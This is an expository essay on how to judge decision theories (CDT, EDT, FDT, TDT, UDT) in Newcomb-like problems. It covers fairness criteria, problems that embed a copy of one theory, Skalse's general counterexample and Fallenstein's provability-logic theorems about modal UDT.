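Ahmed has a point, but if his objection undermines Wells's comparison, it undermines the original taunt too. As Weatherson notes, the players in Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, since the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one.

Weatherson adds a game that avoids the complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the chooser sees it. She publicly plays Up or Down. A demon, who has already predicted her plan for heads and her plan for tails, then guesses how the coin landed. If her play tells him nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

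| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should play Up on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT expects 44 from Down, because the demon will have foreseen it. She expects only 34 from Up, because a demon who expects Up whichever way the coin lands has to guess the result. She therefore plays Down, which reveals the coin's result to the demon, and she averages 42 overall. Causal decision theorists disagree about cases like this one, but some versions of CDT recommend Up on tails too. A follower of those versions reveals nothing about the coin and averages 127.

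Weatherson doesn't conclude that CDT is right. If *x* replaces the 400, the causal player averages (108 + *x*)/4, which is less than 42 when *x* is below 60. But *x* matters only on heads, where both players do the same thing. The winner therefore depends on a number that neither theory considers at the one point where they disagree. He thinks defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to riches, but he leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT can.

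### Whose winnings to compare

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) looks for a fair comparison through a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes on a game show, and Chloe, who two-boxes. The transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $110,000. Erica would compare what any two people with the same options, evidence and desires would make if each faced the same choice repeatedly. Chloe objects that Erica's series of games has far more money in it than hers.

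R(B | A) is the average payoff of choosing B in the circumstances that a person who chooses A should expect to face. Erica calls A irrational if R(A | A) is less than R(B | B). Chloe would instead compare R(A | A) with R(B | A). By that standard one-boxing is irrational, because Erica made $900,000 and would have made $910,000 by two-boxing in the same series of games.

Chloe's standard breaks down in a game with two doors. The predictor puts $100 behind the door she doesn't expect the player to open, and she is right 80% of the time. Whichever door a player opens, she averages $20 and the other door would have averaged $80, so both choices come out irrational. Chloe's solution is to measure how much each choice wastes:

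> loss(A) = R(B | A) − R(A | A)

A choice is irrational if the alternative wastes less. Choosing either door wastes $60, so neither choice is irrational. One-boxing wastes $10,000, while two-boxing adds $10,000.

This has an awkward result in a third game. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if she expected X. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take X average $10 and people who take Y average $20. But taking X wastes $10, because players leave an average of $10 more in the other envelope than they take, while taking Y wastes $70. Chloe therefore takes X and ends up with half as much money as Erica. Chloe accepts that rational people can expect to be poorer, because she thinks what counts is the money their choices create, not the money the predictor gave them. Her view is consistent, but it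 means that someone who sets a test can't judge how rational players are by how much money they end up with.

Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), doubts that any comparison of winnings will satisfy both sides. Such a comparison is fair only between people who face the same choice, and the two camps disagree about what counts as the same choice. A causal decision theorist holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the boxes, and finds that two-boxers do better. An evidential decision theorist holds fixed what the agent knows, and finds that one-boxers do better. Defenders of FDT go further and treat two people as facing the same problem even when one can see a million and the other an empty box. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own causal standard from neutral premises, and he doesn't think anyone else can justify theirs.

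A blackmail letter that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss shows how much depends on the method of counting. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who knows the truth, and can predict her, sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. People who pay therefore get the letter only when their houses are sound, and people who refuse get it only when their houses are infested. If one house in ten has termites, the average losses are:

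| | People who pay | People who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with or without a letter | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| Only those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

EDT recommends paying, and CDT and FDT recommend refusing. Among people who receive letters, the payers look far better off. But paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites, and over the whole population payers end up with less money. The whole population seems the right group to count, because whether someone gets a letter depends partly on whether their house is sound. A causal decision theorist who agrees should notice that one-boxers in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem can likewise ask us to count everyone who plays, not only those who find a full box.

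### Parfit's hitchhiker

Two-boxers complain that Newcomb's predictor has rigged the game. In Yudkowsky's version of the complaint, she might as well pay people for believing that the sky is green. He replies that her payments depend only on what people decide. He also points out that a follower of CDT, given the chance before the prediction, would irrevocably resolve to take one box, but would see no point in resolving not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. So even by the standards of CDT, a predictor differs from a lesion in a way that matters.

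A problem named for the philosopher Derek Parfit has a less exotic predictor, a driver who is very good at spotting lies. She finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take him to town if he will pay her from a cash machine when they arrive, but she can't enforce the deal. Once in town, a selfish hitchhiker would gain nothing by paying, so he wouldn't pay. If he knows this in advance, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she drives off without him.

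The reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* notes that the driver, unlike an alien who runs odd experiments, acts for understandable reasons. If the detour costs her $20 and the promised reward is $100, she makes money on average only when the chance of payment is above one in five. Even a completely selfish driver therefore has a reason to find out whether the hitchhiker is the sort of person who would pay. Lenders and employers have similar reasons.

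Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000, the cost of being left behind at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%. Hitchhikers who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who wouldn't lose $990,000. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money once in town, and FDT recommends paying. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent decides whether to give up $1,000 after seeing the million. Yudkowsky and Soares find it suspicious that many philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that philosophers treat the two problems differently because dying in the desert is a vivid image, or because they feel they owe a rescuer something.

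The driver's motives answer the charge that only a crank would set such a test, but they don't show that paying is rational once the ride is over. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is useful to be someone who keeps promises, and still say that the act of paying costs $1,000 and achieves nothing. She can also point out that most real hitchhikers would pay because they care about keeping their word, and that under CDT anyone who cares about it enough should pay.

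### Is "fair" a principled class?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that somebody can punish agents for following any given decision theory. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. No theory does best in every possible problem, so they limit their claim to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They write that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT on fair problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than another theory.

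The restriction is useful for excluding some objections. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that FDT makes its followers worse off in the actual world, because academic philosophers will think them silly, and would make them much worse off if a government tortured anyone who believed it. A reply to the essay points out that the same could be said of any theory.

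In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If the word refers to what the behaviour is evidence for, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it refers to what would have been different had the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT wins in many, though not all, fair problems, but he calls it peculiar and tailored to FDT.

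The charge that the class of fair problems is tailored to FDT seems only half right. One can define the class without mentioning any theory, by excluding problems that reward or punish agents based on their source code. That rules out a mind reader who pays followers of EDT, as well as one who pays followers of FDT. But the way FDT's defenders evaluate decision theories does favour FDT.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she expected the agent to take the right one, and she explained this in a note. FDT recommends taking the left box. MacAskill thinks this is enough to reject the theory, since an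 agent who knows the outcome of every option should surely take the best one.

The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do. Out of a trillion trillion people who would go left, about one burns to death and the rest save $100. A judge who scores policies over everyone who enters will therefore prefer going left, unless she values a life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars. But if she scores only people who have read the note and seen the bomb, she will find that everyone who goes left dies. She can't use the informal sense of fairness to decide which group to score.

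In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, argues that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. The judge then evaluates each policy from the start of that procedure, using the probabilities that the procedure fixes. This rule is good for test writers because it requires them to explain how agents came to have bombs in front of them. But it isn't neutral, because updateless decision theory already tells agents to choose policies this way. A causal decision theorist who accepts the rule as a measure of rationality has therefore given up most of her case.

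Predictors who don't model the agent's reasoning also pose a problem for FDT. MacAskill imagines one who predicts that Scots will take one box and the English will take two. On the most natural interpretation, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, even though the one-boxers still end up rich. Neal reaches a similar verdict about a version of Newcomb's problem that an experimenter could run, where the argument from riches counts as much against FDT as against CDT. Defenders of FDT can answer that the problem is unfair because a predictor who goes by nationality isn't responding to behaviour. That is correct by their definition of fairness, but it is roughly the same defence that Rachel gave to Irene.

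In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and happy. The father's choice is in the past, so any two sons of this father who make the same choice get the same life, and the problem looks fair. The son does worse by following FDT because the environment contains a fixed copy of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that their informal definition can't yet handle problems built from a copy of one theory.

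### Weighing problems by how often they come up

A judge could give up on fairness altogether. She would list the problems that an agent might meet, estimate how likely each one is, and score a theory by its average payoff. If problem *i* has probability *wᵢ* and followers of theory T average *Vᵢ*(T) in it, the score is

> score(T) = Σ *wᵢ* × *Vᵢ*(T)

Problems that reward an agent for choosing options alphabetically are still included but get almost no weight, because hardly anyone offers such rewards. Parfit's hitchhiker gets more weight because people rely on each other's promises all the time.

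Changing the weights can easily reverse a verdict. Suppose an agent will meet either Newcomb's predictor or the mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On average, one-boxers get $979,000 more than two-boxers from the predictor and $1,000,000 less from an infallible mind reader, so they do better overall only if the chance of meeting the predictor is more than about 50.5%.

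Schwarz considers much the same measure when he asks what an engineer should build to score the most over an agent's lifetime. He doesn't think FDT is bound to win. An engineer could also make a CDT agent vengeful, so that it would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay, or make it care about other people, so that it cooperates with its twin. Agents like these would do well in a world like ours, where hardly anyone meets Newcomb's predictor. The score would then depend on the agent's goals as much as on its decision theory.

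The weights can also depend on the agent. People who are known to refuse blackmail seldom receive blackmail letters, so any estimate of how often letters arrive has to be made for a particular kind of recipient. MacAskill points out that the best program to run is unlikely to be CDT, EDT or FDT. A brain that tried to calculate expected values at every moment would never get anything done, so rules of thumb that need little computation would do better than all three.

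He also distinguishes the best procedure to follow from the standard that makes an act right. In chess, for example, "don't bring your queen out early" is good advice, but it doesn't define winning. Weighing problems by likelihood is a sensible way to pick a procedure, but it doesn't settle whether the hitchhiker acts rationally when he hands over the money. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment Theory* (2026) similarly attributes the impasse over FDT to the two sides pursuing different projects.

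### Losing money when one could walk away

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer set a stricter standard for counterexamples to a decision theory. Every theory does worse than some rival in some problem, so doing worse than a rival doesn't by itself count against a theory. It does count against a theory if an agent following it could walk away at no cost but instead makes a choice that predictably loses money.

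In one example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer can't randomise. The buyer's probabilities that the seller expected her to buy box 1 and box 2 can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is ½ or less, and that box has at least a ½ chance of containing $3. CDT treats the contents as fixed, so it values buying that box at no less than ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 and recommends buying something. But whichever box the buyer chooses contains $3 only when the seller was wrong, which is a quarter of the time. The buyer therefore loses 25 cents on average, and the seller makes about $250 from 1,000 sales.

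Rachel's reply doesn't work here. The seller never expects anyone to buy both boxes, so at least one of them always contains $3, and the buyer can't say that there was no money to be had. She also can't say that the seller's prediction forced a loss on her, because walking away leaves her with what she came with, whatever the seller predicted. She can insist that each purchase was the best bet given what she could control, but this defense is harder to maintain when she is about to pay again.

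The standard does not fault a theory for failing to win prizes. Two-boxers pass it in Newcomb's problem, since they always leave with at least $1,000. EDT passes it in Wells's problem, provided that its followers may decline to play. They would expect to lose $1,000 by playing, so they would decline, missing the $1,000 gain that followers of CDT make but losing nothing. EDT less clearly passes in the case of the termite letter. Its followers pay $1,000 that nobody can force them to pay, although they would deny that refusing counts as walking away unharmed, since everyone who receives the letter and refuses turns out to have termites.

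### Questions for someone judging a test

- Would a different program that behaves the same way in the problem get the same payoff?
- How do agents get into the situation, and does the score include those who never reach the final choice?
- If the winners had better options than the losers, did their own decisions bring those options about, or something like eye colour?
- Would the losing theory still lose if the environment contained a copy of its rival instead?
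- Does anyone have an ordinary reason to set this problem, and how often will the agent meet it?
- Could the loser have walked away with nothing lost?
- Is the aim to judge a single choice or to decide which program to build?

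## Checking whether a fair-looking problem singles out one theory

An environment can ignore the player's program and still work against one theory, because it may contain a program of its own. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a forum post by drnickbone, describes two such problems, both aimed at timeless decision theory (TDT). TDT is the forerunner of FDT and takes one box in Newcomb's problem for much the same reason.

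For contrast, drnickbone starts with an openly unfair problem called Discrimination. The predictor, Omega, puts $1,000 in box A. It also puts $1,000,000 in box B, unless it detects that the player runs TDT. If a TDT player and a CDT player both take only box B, the TDT player gets nothing and the CDT player gets $1,000,000. The problem is code-dependent, so this result is no evidence against TDT.

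### A copy in the environment

In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem before the player comes in. Omega then puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took one box, and nothing if that agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 as usual. Omega doesn't examine the player, but it tells her all of this except what the simulated agent chose.

Written as a universe program, Problem 1 differs from Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem by one name:

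```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    # call to a fixed TDT program
    box2 = 1000000 if (TDT() == 1) else 0
    # call to the player
    return box2 if (A() == 1) else (box1 + box2)
```

A TDT player reasons that she and the simulated agent run the same procedure on the same question, so they will give the same answer. If the answer is "both boxes", she gets $1,000. If it is "one box", she gets $1,000,000, so she takes one box. A CDT player takes both boxes, as always, and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so she takes both as well. Box A could hold almost $1,000,000 without changing the TDT player's choice, and the others would then win nearly twice as much.

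The problem passes the swap test. Every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,001,000, whatever code they run. But the TDT player can never collect the larger sum, because `A()` and `TDT()` always return the same choice when she is the player.

Some readers of the post suspected an infinite regress, because the simulated agent also hears about a simulation. There is no regress if the simulated agent reasons about the text of `U` instead of running it. But Omega tells the simulated agent something false, unless it words the announcement as "either I have run a simulation, or you are in it".

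### Why randomising does not rescue TDT

An agent that faces a good predictor can often protect itself by tossing a coin. Suppose Omega simulates a TDT agent once and hides a prize in whichever of two boxes the agent didn't take. If TDT is deterministic, its followers always lose, and anyone else who can work out what it does always wins. If TDT tosses a coin, everyone wins half the time, because nobody can tell how the simulated coin landed.

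This defence fails in Problem 2, where the player may take one of ten numbered boxes. Omega has worked out how likely a TDT agent is to take each box, and has put $1,000,000 in the least likely one. If several boxes tie for least likely, it uses the lowest-numbered one.

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that the simulated agent takes box *i*. The real TDT player takes the boxes with the same probabilities, so her chance of winning is the smallest of these ten probabilities. They add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The best she can do is take each box with probability 1/10. All ten boxes then tie, the prize goes in box 1, and she wins one time in ten. Any other player who can follow this reasoning takes box 1 and wins every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT player would win one time in a thousand.

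Randomising hides which box the simulated agent takes, but Omega relies only on the agent's probabilities, which everyone can calculate, and a tie-breaking rule that everyone knows. If Omega broke ties at random, every player would have only a 10% chance of picking the right box. The same would happen if Omega estimated the probabilities by running the agent a few thousand times and counting its choices, because chance would then decide which box had the lowest count. The problem therefore requires Omega to read exact probabilities from the agent's code.

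### Telling oneself apart from the copy

In a follow-up post, *sneaky strategies for tdt* (2012), drnickbone looks for strategies that would let TDT do better. If Omega publishes the code of the agent it simulated, a TDT player could reconstruct her own code, compare the two, and take both boxes in Problem 1 unless they match exactly.

A reader of the first post illustrated this with two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment giving their names. Omega simulates Alice. When Alice is the player, she can't tell herself apart from the simulated agent, so she takes one box. Bob sees that the simulated code isn't his, while the simulated Alice saw her own code. Because their inputs differ, he can take both boxes without implying that she did.

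This looks dangerous in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two CliqueBots defect against each other if their source code differs by even a comment. The reader argued that Alice and Bob would still cooperate there, because each sees a program that matches its own apart from the name, so their situations are symmetric. That seems right, but it requires a program that can recognise which differences matter, and neither post provides one.

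Alice still loses on the problem in which Omega simulates Alice. Omega can also make the other TDT agents lose by picking the simulated agent's code at random from all TDT programs and keeping it secret, so that no TDT player can rule out being the simulated agent.

drnickbone's trick for Problem 2 is neater. Each TDT program computes a "favourite number", either 1 or 2, from a scrambled version of its own code, and always takes that box. If the simulated agent takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability and the prize goes to box 2; if it takes box 2, the prize goes to box 1. A player who doesn't know which program Omega simulated has a 50% chance of winning with either box, and a CDT player can't do any better. The trick fails if the simulated program's code is published, because a player running that program is back to a 10% chance and everybody else knows where the prize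 is.

TDT players could also resolve never to let a rival win more than they do. In Problem 1 they would all take both boxes, and so would the simulated agent, so everyone would get $1,000. Each TDT player would give up $999,000 to stop a CDT player from getting $1,000 more than she does.

Omega doesn't have to mention TDT. In another variant, it draws the simulated agent from a large population that follows many different theories. If a fraction *s* of them decide as the TDT player does, taking one box gains her *s* × $1,000,000 on average and costs her $1,000. She therefore takes one box whenever *s* is above one in a thousand, and the CDT player still ends up $1,000 ahead of her.

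The simplest population has two members. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The TDT player takes one box and averages $500,000. The CDT player takes both and averages $501,000. This can't be bias in the choice of copy, because Omega is equally likely to simulate either theory. The average winnings for a theory depend on what both theories do:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
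|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is worth $499,000 more to a theory's followers than taking both, whatever the other theory's followers do. CDT's followers win more only because they share the benefit of TDT's one-boxing, while TDT's followers share the cost of CDT's two-boxing. This seems a poor reason to prefer CDT, although CDT wins by the usual method of comparing winnings.

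### A version for every theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows how to construct a counterexample to any decision theory X. The player may take only one of two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem, and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The player knows this rule. Skalse calls the problem DP(X).

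Let *p* be the probability with which a follower of X takes the opaque box when X leaves the choice open. There are three cases:

| What X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | (1 − *p*) × $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, the rival theory does the opposite of X and gets $1,000 more. In the third, the rival takes the transparent box. A follower of X who tosses a coin to choose averages $500. One who always takes the transparent box ties with the rival, but following X doesn't guarantee the tie because X doesn't tell her to take that box. (Skalse remarks that a follower who always takes the opaque box would find $2,000, but under the problem's rule that box is empty.) Someone could patch X by adding an instruction to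 take the transparent box in DP(X), but the patched theory, X+, then faces DP(X+).

If a theory's advice depends on the player's prior beliefs, the environment can use the advice that X gives to someone with those beliefs. Whoever sets up the boxes only has to compute what X permits, and doesn't need to predict the player or know which theory she follows.

The loser in DP(X) also lacks the excuse that two-boxers use in Newcomb's problem. Joyce's Rachel could say that Irene had a million dollars in front of her and Rachel didn't. In DP(X), every player finds the same amounts in the same boxes, and the follower of X could have gotten the extra $1,000 by taking the other box.

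Skalse assumes that X always permits something, which is doubtful for some theories. For example, a player may know that she follows CDT and be able to work out what it permits. If CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque one holds $2,000, so CDT requires her to take the opaque box instead. If CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty, so CDT requires her to leave it. The same kind of contradiction prevented Lewis's predictor from rewarding whatever is irrational according to EDT.

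FDT does have an answer, which is to take the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000 if its procedure returns "transparent" and nothing if it returns "opaque". By taking the transparent box, they leave $2,000 for anyone who follows a different theory.

### The evil problem in provability logic

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, who also worked on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem. In this version a theory always has a definite answer. The setting is Gödel–Löb logic (GL), whose formulas combine ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), the usual connectives and the provability operator □. GL captures the general laws of what PA can prove about its own proofs. With two actions and two outcomes, the definitions are:

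- An **agent** is a pair of sentences A = (A₁, A₂), exactly one of which is true. A₁ states that the agent takes action 1, and A₂ that it takes action 2.
- A **decision problem** P(a) is a pair of formulas with a slot for an agent *a*. P₁(a) states that the agent gets the best outcome, and P₂(a) that it gets the second best.
- A **decision theory** T(u) is a pair of formulas with a slot for a universe *u*, which may appear only inside a □. As in Slepnev's setting, the agent can prove things about the universe but can't run it.

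Write a ↔ b for "*a* and *b* take the same action". A problem is *extensional* if agents that take the same action get the same outcome:

> (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

It is *provably extensional* if GL proves this formula. GL always proves it when the slot for the agent never appears inside a □, because the formula is then true by ordinary propositional logic.

A slot inside a □ can break extensionality. Compare an agent that simply takes action 1 with an agent that takes action 1 if and only if PA is consistent. Both take action 1, since PA is consistent, but PA can prove this only about the first. A problem that pays out when □a₁ holds would pay one agent and not the other. (Environments that act on proofs about the agent raise further difficulties of their own.)

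The proof relies on the fixed-point theorem for GL. If a formula φ(p) contains *p* only inside boxes, some sentence ψ satisfies GL ⊢ ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such sentences are provably equivalent. For example, the program that returns C when it finds a proof that it returns C has □p as its φ(p), and the fixed point is ⊤ by Löb's theorem. Because a theory mentions the universe only inside boxes, the theorem gives every theory exactly one action on every problem.

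The construction then goes as follows.

1. Define a rule F that compares two agents. F₁(a, b) is ¬(a ↔ b), and F₂(a, b) is a ↔ b. Agent *a* gets the best outcome if it differs from *b*, and the second best if it matches.
2. Take any theory T, and use the fixed-point theorem to find B such that GL ⊢ B ↔ T(F(B, B)). B is what T does in a universe that compares B with itself.
3. Put B into the environment as the copy by defining P(a) as F(a, B). The slot *a* is still open for the player, but B is now a fixed pair of sentences.
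4. P is provably extensional, because *a* appears in it only outside boxes.
5. T's action on P is the A for which GL ⊢ A ↔ T(P(A)). B fits this description, since P(B) is F(B, B) and step 2 gives B ↔ T(F(B, B)). Fixed points are unique, so T's action on P is B.
6. T therefore matches the copy and gets the second-best outcome.
7. A rival that takes action 2 when the copy takes action 1, and action 1 otherwise, gets the best outcome.

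The same rule works with more actions, and if there are more outcomes, the environment never produces the worse ones. So for every theory of this form, including UDT, there is a provably extensional problem on which it gets a worse outcome than a simple rival does. Fallenstein calls these problems "evil".

### Do the two players face the same problem?

One way to defend the loser is to deny that the two players faced equivalent situations. Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Situations are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states, actions, consequences and utilities. They are *experientially* equivalent if the players observe the same things before choosing, and *epistemically* equivalent if the players assign the same probability to every proposition.

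Followers of X and of a rival Y in DP(X) are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, their situations differ epistemically. As a follower of X becomes sure that X will have her take the transparent box, she also becomes sure that the opaque one is full, while a follower of Y learns nothing about the boxes from her own choice. Commenters on *Problematic Problems for TDT* similarly complained that in drnickbone's problems, everyone except the TDT player knows that Omega didn't simulate them. The TDT player lacks this knowledge because of the theory she follows, whatever she decides.

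The difference is real, but relying on it creates a serious problem for a defender of FDT. Skalse points out that a judge who demands epistemic equivalence would also have to reject the comparison in Newcomb's problem, at least when the players can predict their own choices. Yudkowsky and Soares write that their main case for FDT is that it performs much better in various dilemmas, so they would have trouble accepting a standard that disqualifies the most famous of them.

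A defender could say instead that X recommends the right decision even though Y's followers get more, just as it isn't irrational to turn down a lottery ticket that happens to win. But Skalse notes that someone offered a lottery ticket doesn't know whether it will win, whereas the player in DP(X) has information that logically settles what is in the opaque box. The defender might then argue that X is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would otherwise get nothing. But it is hard to argue that Y's follower is wrong to take $2,000. The rational choice between the same two boxes would then depend on which theory the player follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the players face different problems after all.

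Fallenstein describes the underlying disagreement as one between two counterfactual questions. A judge can ask what would have happened if someone had replaced the agent with a different one. On the evil problem, a replacement could have got the best outcome. The judge can also ask what would have happened if the same agent had chosen differently. Its copy would then have chosen differently too, and the agent would still have come second, so by this standard the loss doesn't count against the agent's theory. But this is also how FDT agents are meant to evaluate their own choices, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to accept the standard as neutral.

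### Giving each theory its own copy

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the right comparison is between Fiona in the "act differently from Fiona" game and Carl in the "act differently from Carl" game.

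For Problem 1, the suggestion gives a table with one column for each theory that Omega might simulate. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, box B is empty. A TDT player can see that her decision doesn't affect what is in the box, so she takes both boxes.

| Player | Omega simulates TDT | Omega simulates CDT |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Down each column, CDT does at least as well as TDT. But against its own copy, TDT gets $1,000,000 and CDT gets $1,000.

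A test designer can make the same check on any universe program. The designer finds every call to an agent other than the player, substitutes each theory's program there in turn, and fills in the table. If a theory falls behind only in the column for its own program, the original problem singled it out.

It is less clear how the check should affect the final score. If Omega always simulates the player's own theory, the call to `TDT()` in the program becomes a call to `A()`, and Problem 1 turns back into Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist already thinks Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so she is unlikely to accept it as a replacement for a problem she wins. Schwarz's Procreation has the same difficulty. If a son who follows CDT must have a father who followed CDT, the son was never born, and FDT wins.

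The other problems become ties or near-ties when each theory faces its own copy. No theory then wins more than 10% of the time in Problem 2, gets more than $1,000 in Skalse's problem, or does better than second best in the evil problem.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) proves a theorem about a problem in which each player faces a version tailored to her. She must take one of *n* boxes. Omega knows her data and prior beliefs, so it can compute the probability she assigns to taking each box. It puts a reward in the lowest-numbered box that she assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* and leaves the rest empty. If she can't rule out any option in advance, she must believe with probability at least 1 − 1/*n* (90% with ten boxes) that she will take a box she considers bad.

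Hoang's problem doesn't single out any theory, but it isn't extensional. Two players who both take box 3 can get different rewards because they had different expectations about themselves. Hoang notes that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, is exempt from the theorem only because Hutter's framework doesn't allow the environment to respond to the agent's uncertainty about its own decisions.

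The repair also requires someone to find the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know a principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another. The conversion is easy when the program contains the name `TDT`. But suppose an engineer works out where the prize goes in Problem 2 and replaces the whole simulation with the instruction "put the prize in box 1". Each box still pays what it did before, but there is no longer a copy to replace. A TDT player who reads the new program takes box 1 and wins. Her earlier loss therefore depended on how the environment computed the payoffs, which a table of payoffs by box can't show.

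### Does the winner just know more?

A comment on Fallenstein's proof offers another defence. To beat UDT on UDT's evil problem, a CDT player has to work out what UDT does and then do something else, which takes longer than UDT's own reasoning. It isn't surprising that a player with more time to think does better. The UDT agent could do just as well if someone told it what the CDT player had decided.

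This doesn't fit Problem 1, where the CDT player takes both boxes without working out anything about TDT and would have done so whatever Omega had simulated. It fits Problem 2 and the evil problem better, because a rival needs to know the copy's answer to win reliably. A program that always takes box 1 also wins Problem 2, but only by luck, and it loses whenever the prize is in another box.

The UDT agent succeeds if it is told the answer, partly because the copy in the environment lacks that fact and so is a different program. If Omega builds a new copy that includes the fact, the two match again, and the agent is back in second place.

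We can also hold a theory to a weaker standard, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do, and ask only that its followers not lose money when they could have declined to play. The evil problems don't cause such losses. If Skalse charged $1,500 to play DP(FDT), a follower of FDT would expect to win only $1,000 and would decline. A rival who takes the opaque box would make $500 after the fee, so FDT's followers miss an opportunity but don't lose money.

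### What UDT can achieve with enough axioms

Fallenstein also proved a positive result about *modal UDT*, Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory in provability logic. The agent works through the outcomes from best to worst:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i:
        if PA + φ proves "if I take action i, I get outcome j":
            return i
return 1
```

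Here φ is an extra axiom. Without one, the agent uses plain PA. The search covers proofs of every length, so the agent needs an oracle, as Slepnev's earlier agent did.

> **Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT using PA + φ gets the best outcome any agent can get.

The proof starts from the fact that in an extensional problem, each action *i* leads to one outcome f(i), whoever takes it. Let φ be the statement that, for each action *i*, the agent that just takes *i* gets f(i). From φ, UDT can prove that if it takes action *i*, it does the same as that agent, so by extensionality it gets f(i) too. Its search therefore finds a proof that some action leads to the best attainable outcome.

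The search cannot stop too early at a misleading proof that some action leads to an outcome better than any agent can get. If it did, UDT would take that action. Since PA and φ are true, the proof's conclusion would also be true, and UDT would get that outcome, which is impossible.

This result is consistent with the evil problem, which is provably extensional, though the two seem to conflict. Every agent has a problem that it fails, but every problem has a version of UDT that succeeds on it. For an evil problem, that version is different from the one whose copy the environment contains.

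In the two-action evil problem for plain UDT, for example, PA proves that UDT matches its copy and so gets the second-best outcome. A proof that some action leads to the best outcome would therefore amount to a proof that UDT doesn't take that action. UDT would take the action if it found such a proof, which would make the proof's conclusion false, so no such proof exists. UDT then looks for a proof that some action leads to the second-best outcome, immediately finds one for action 1, and takes that action. Any agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

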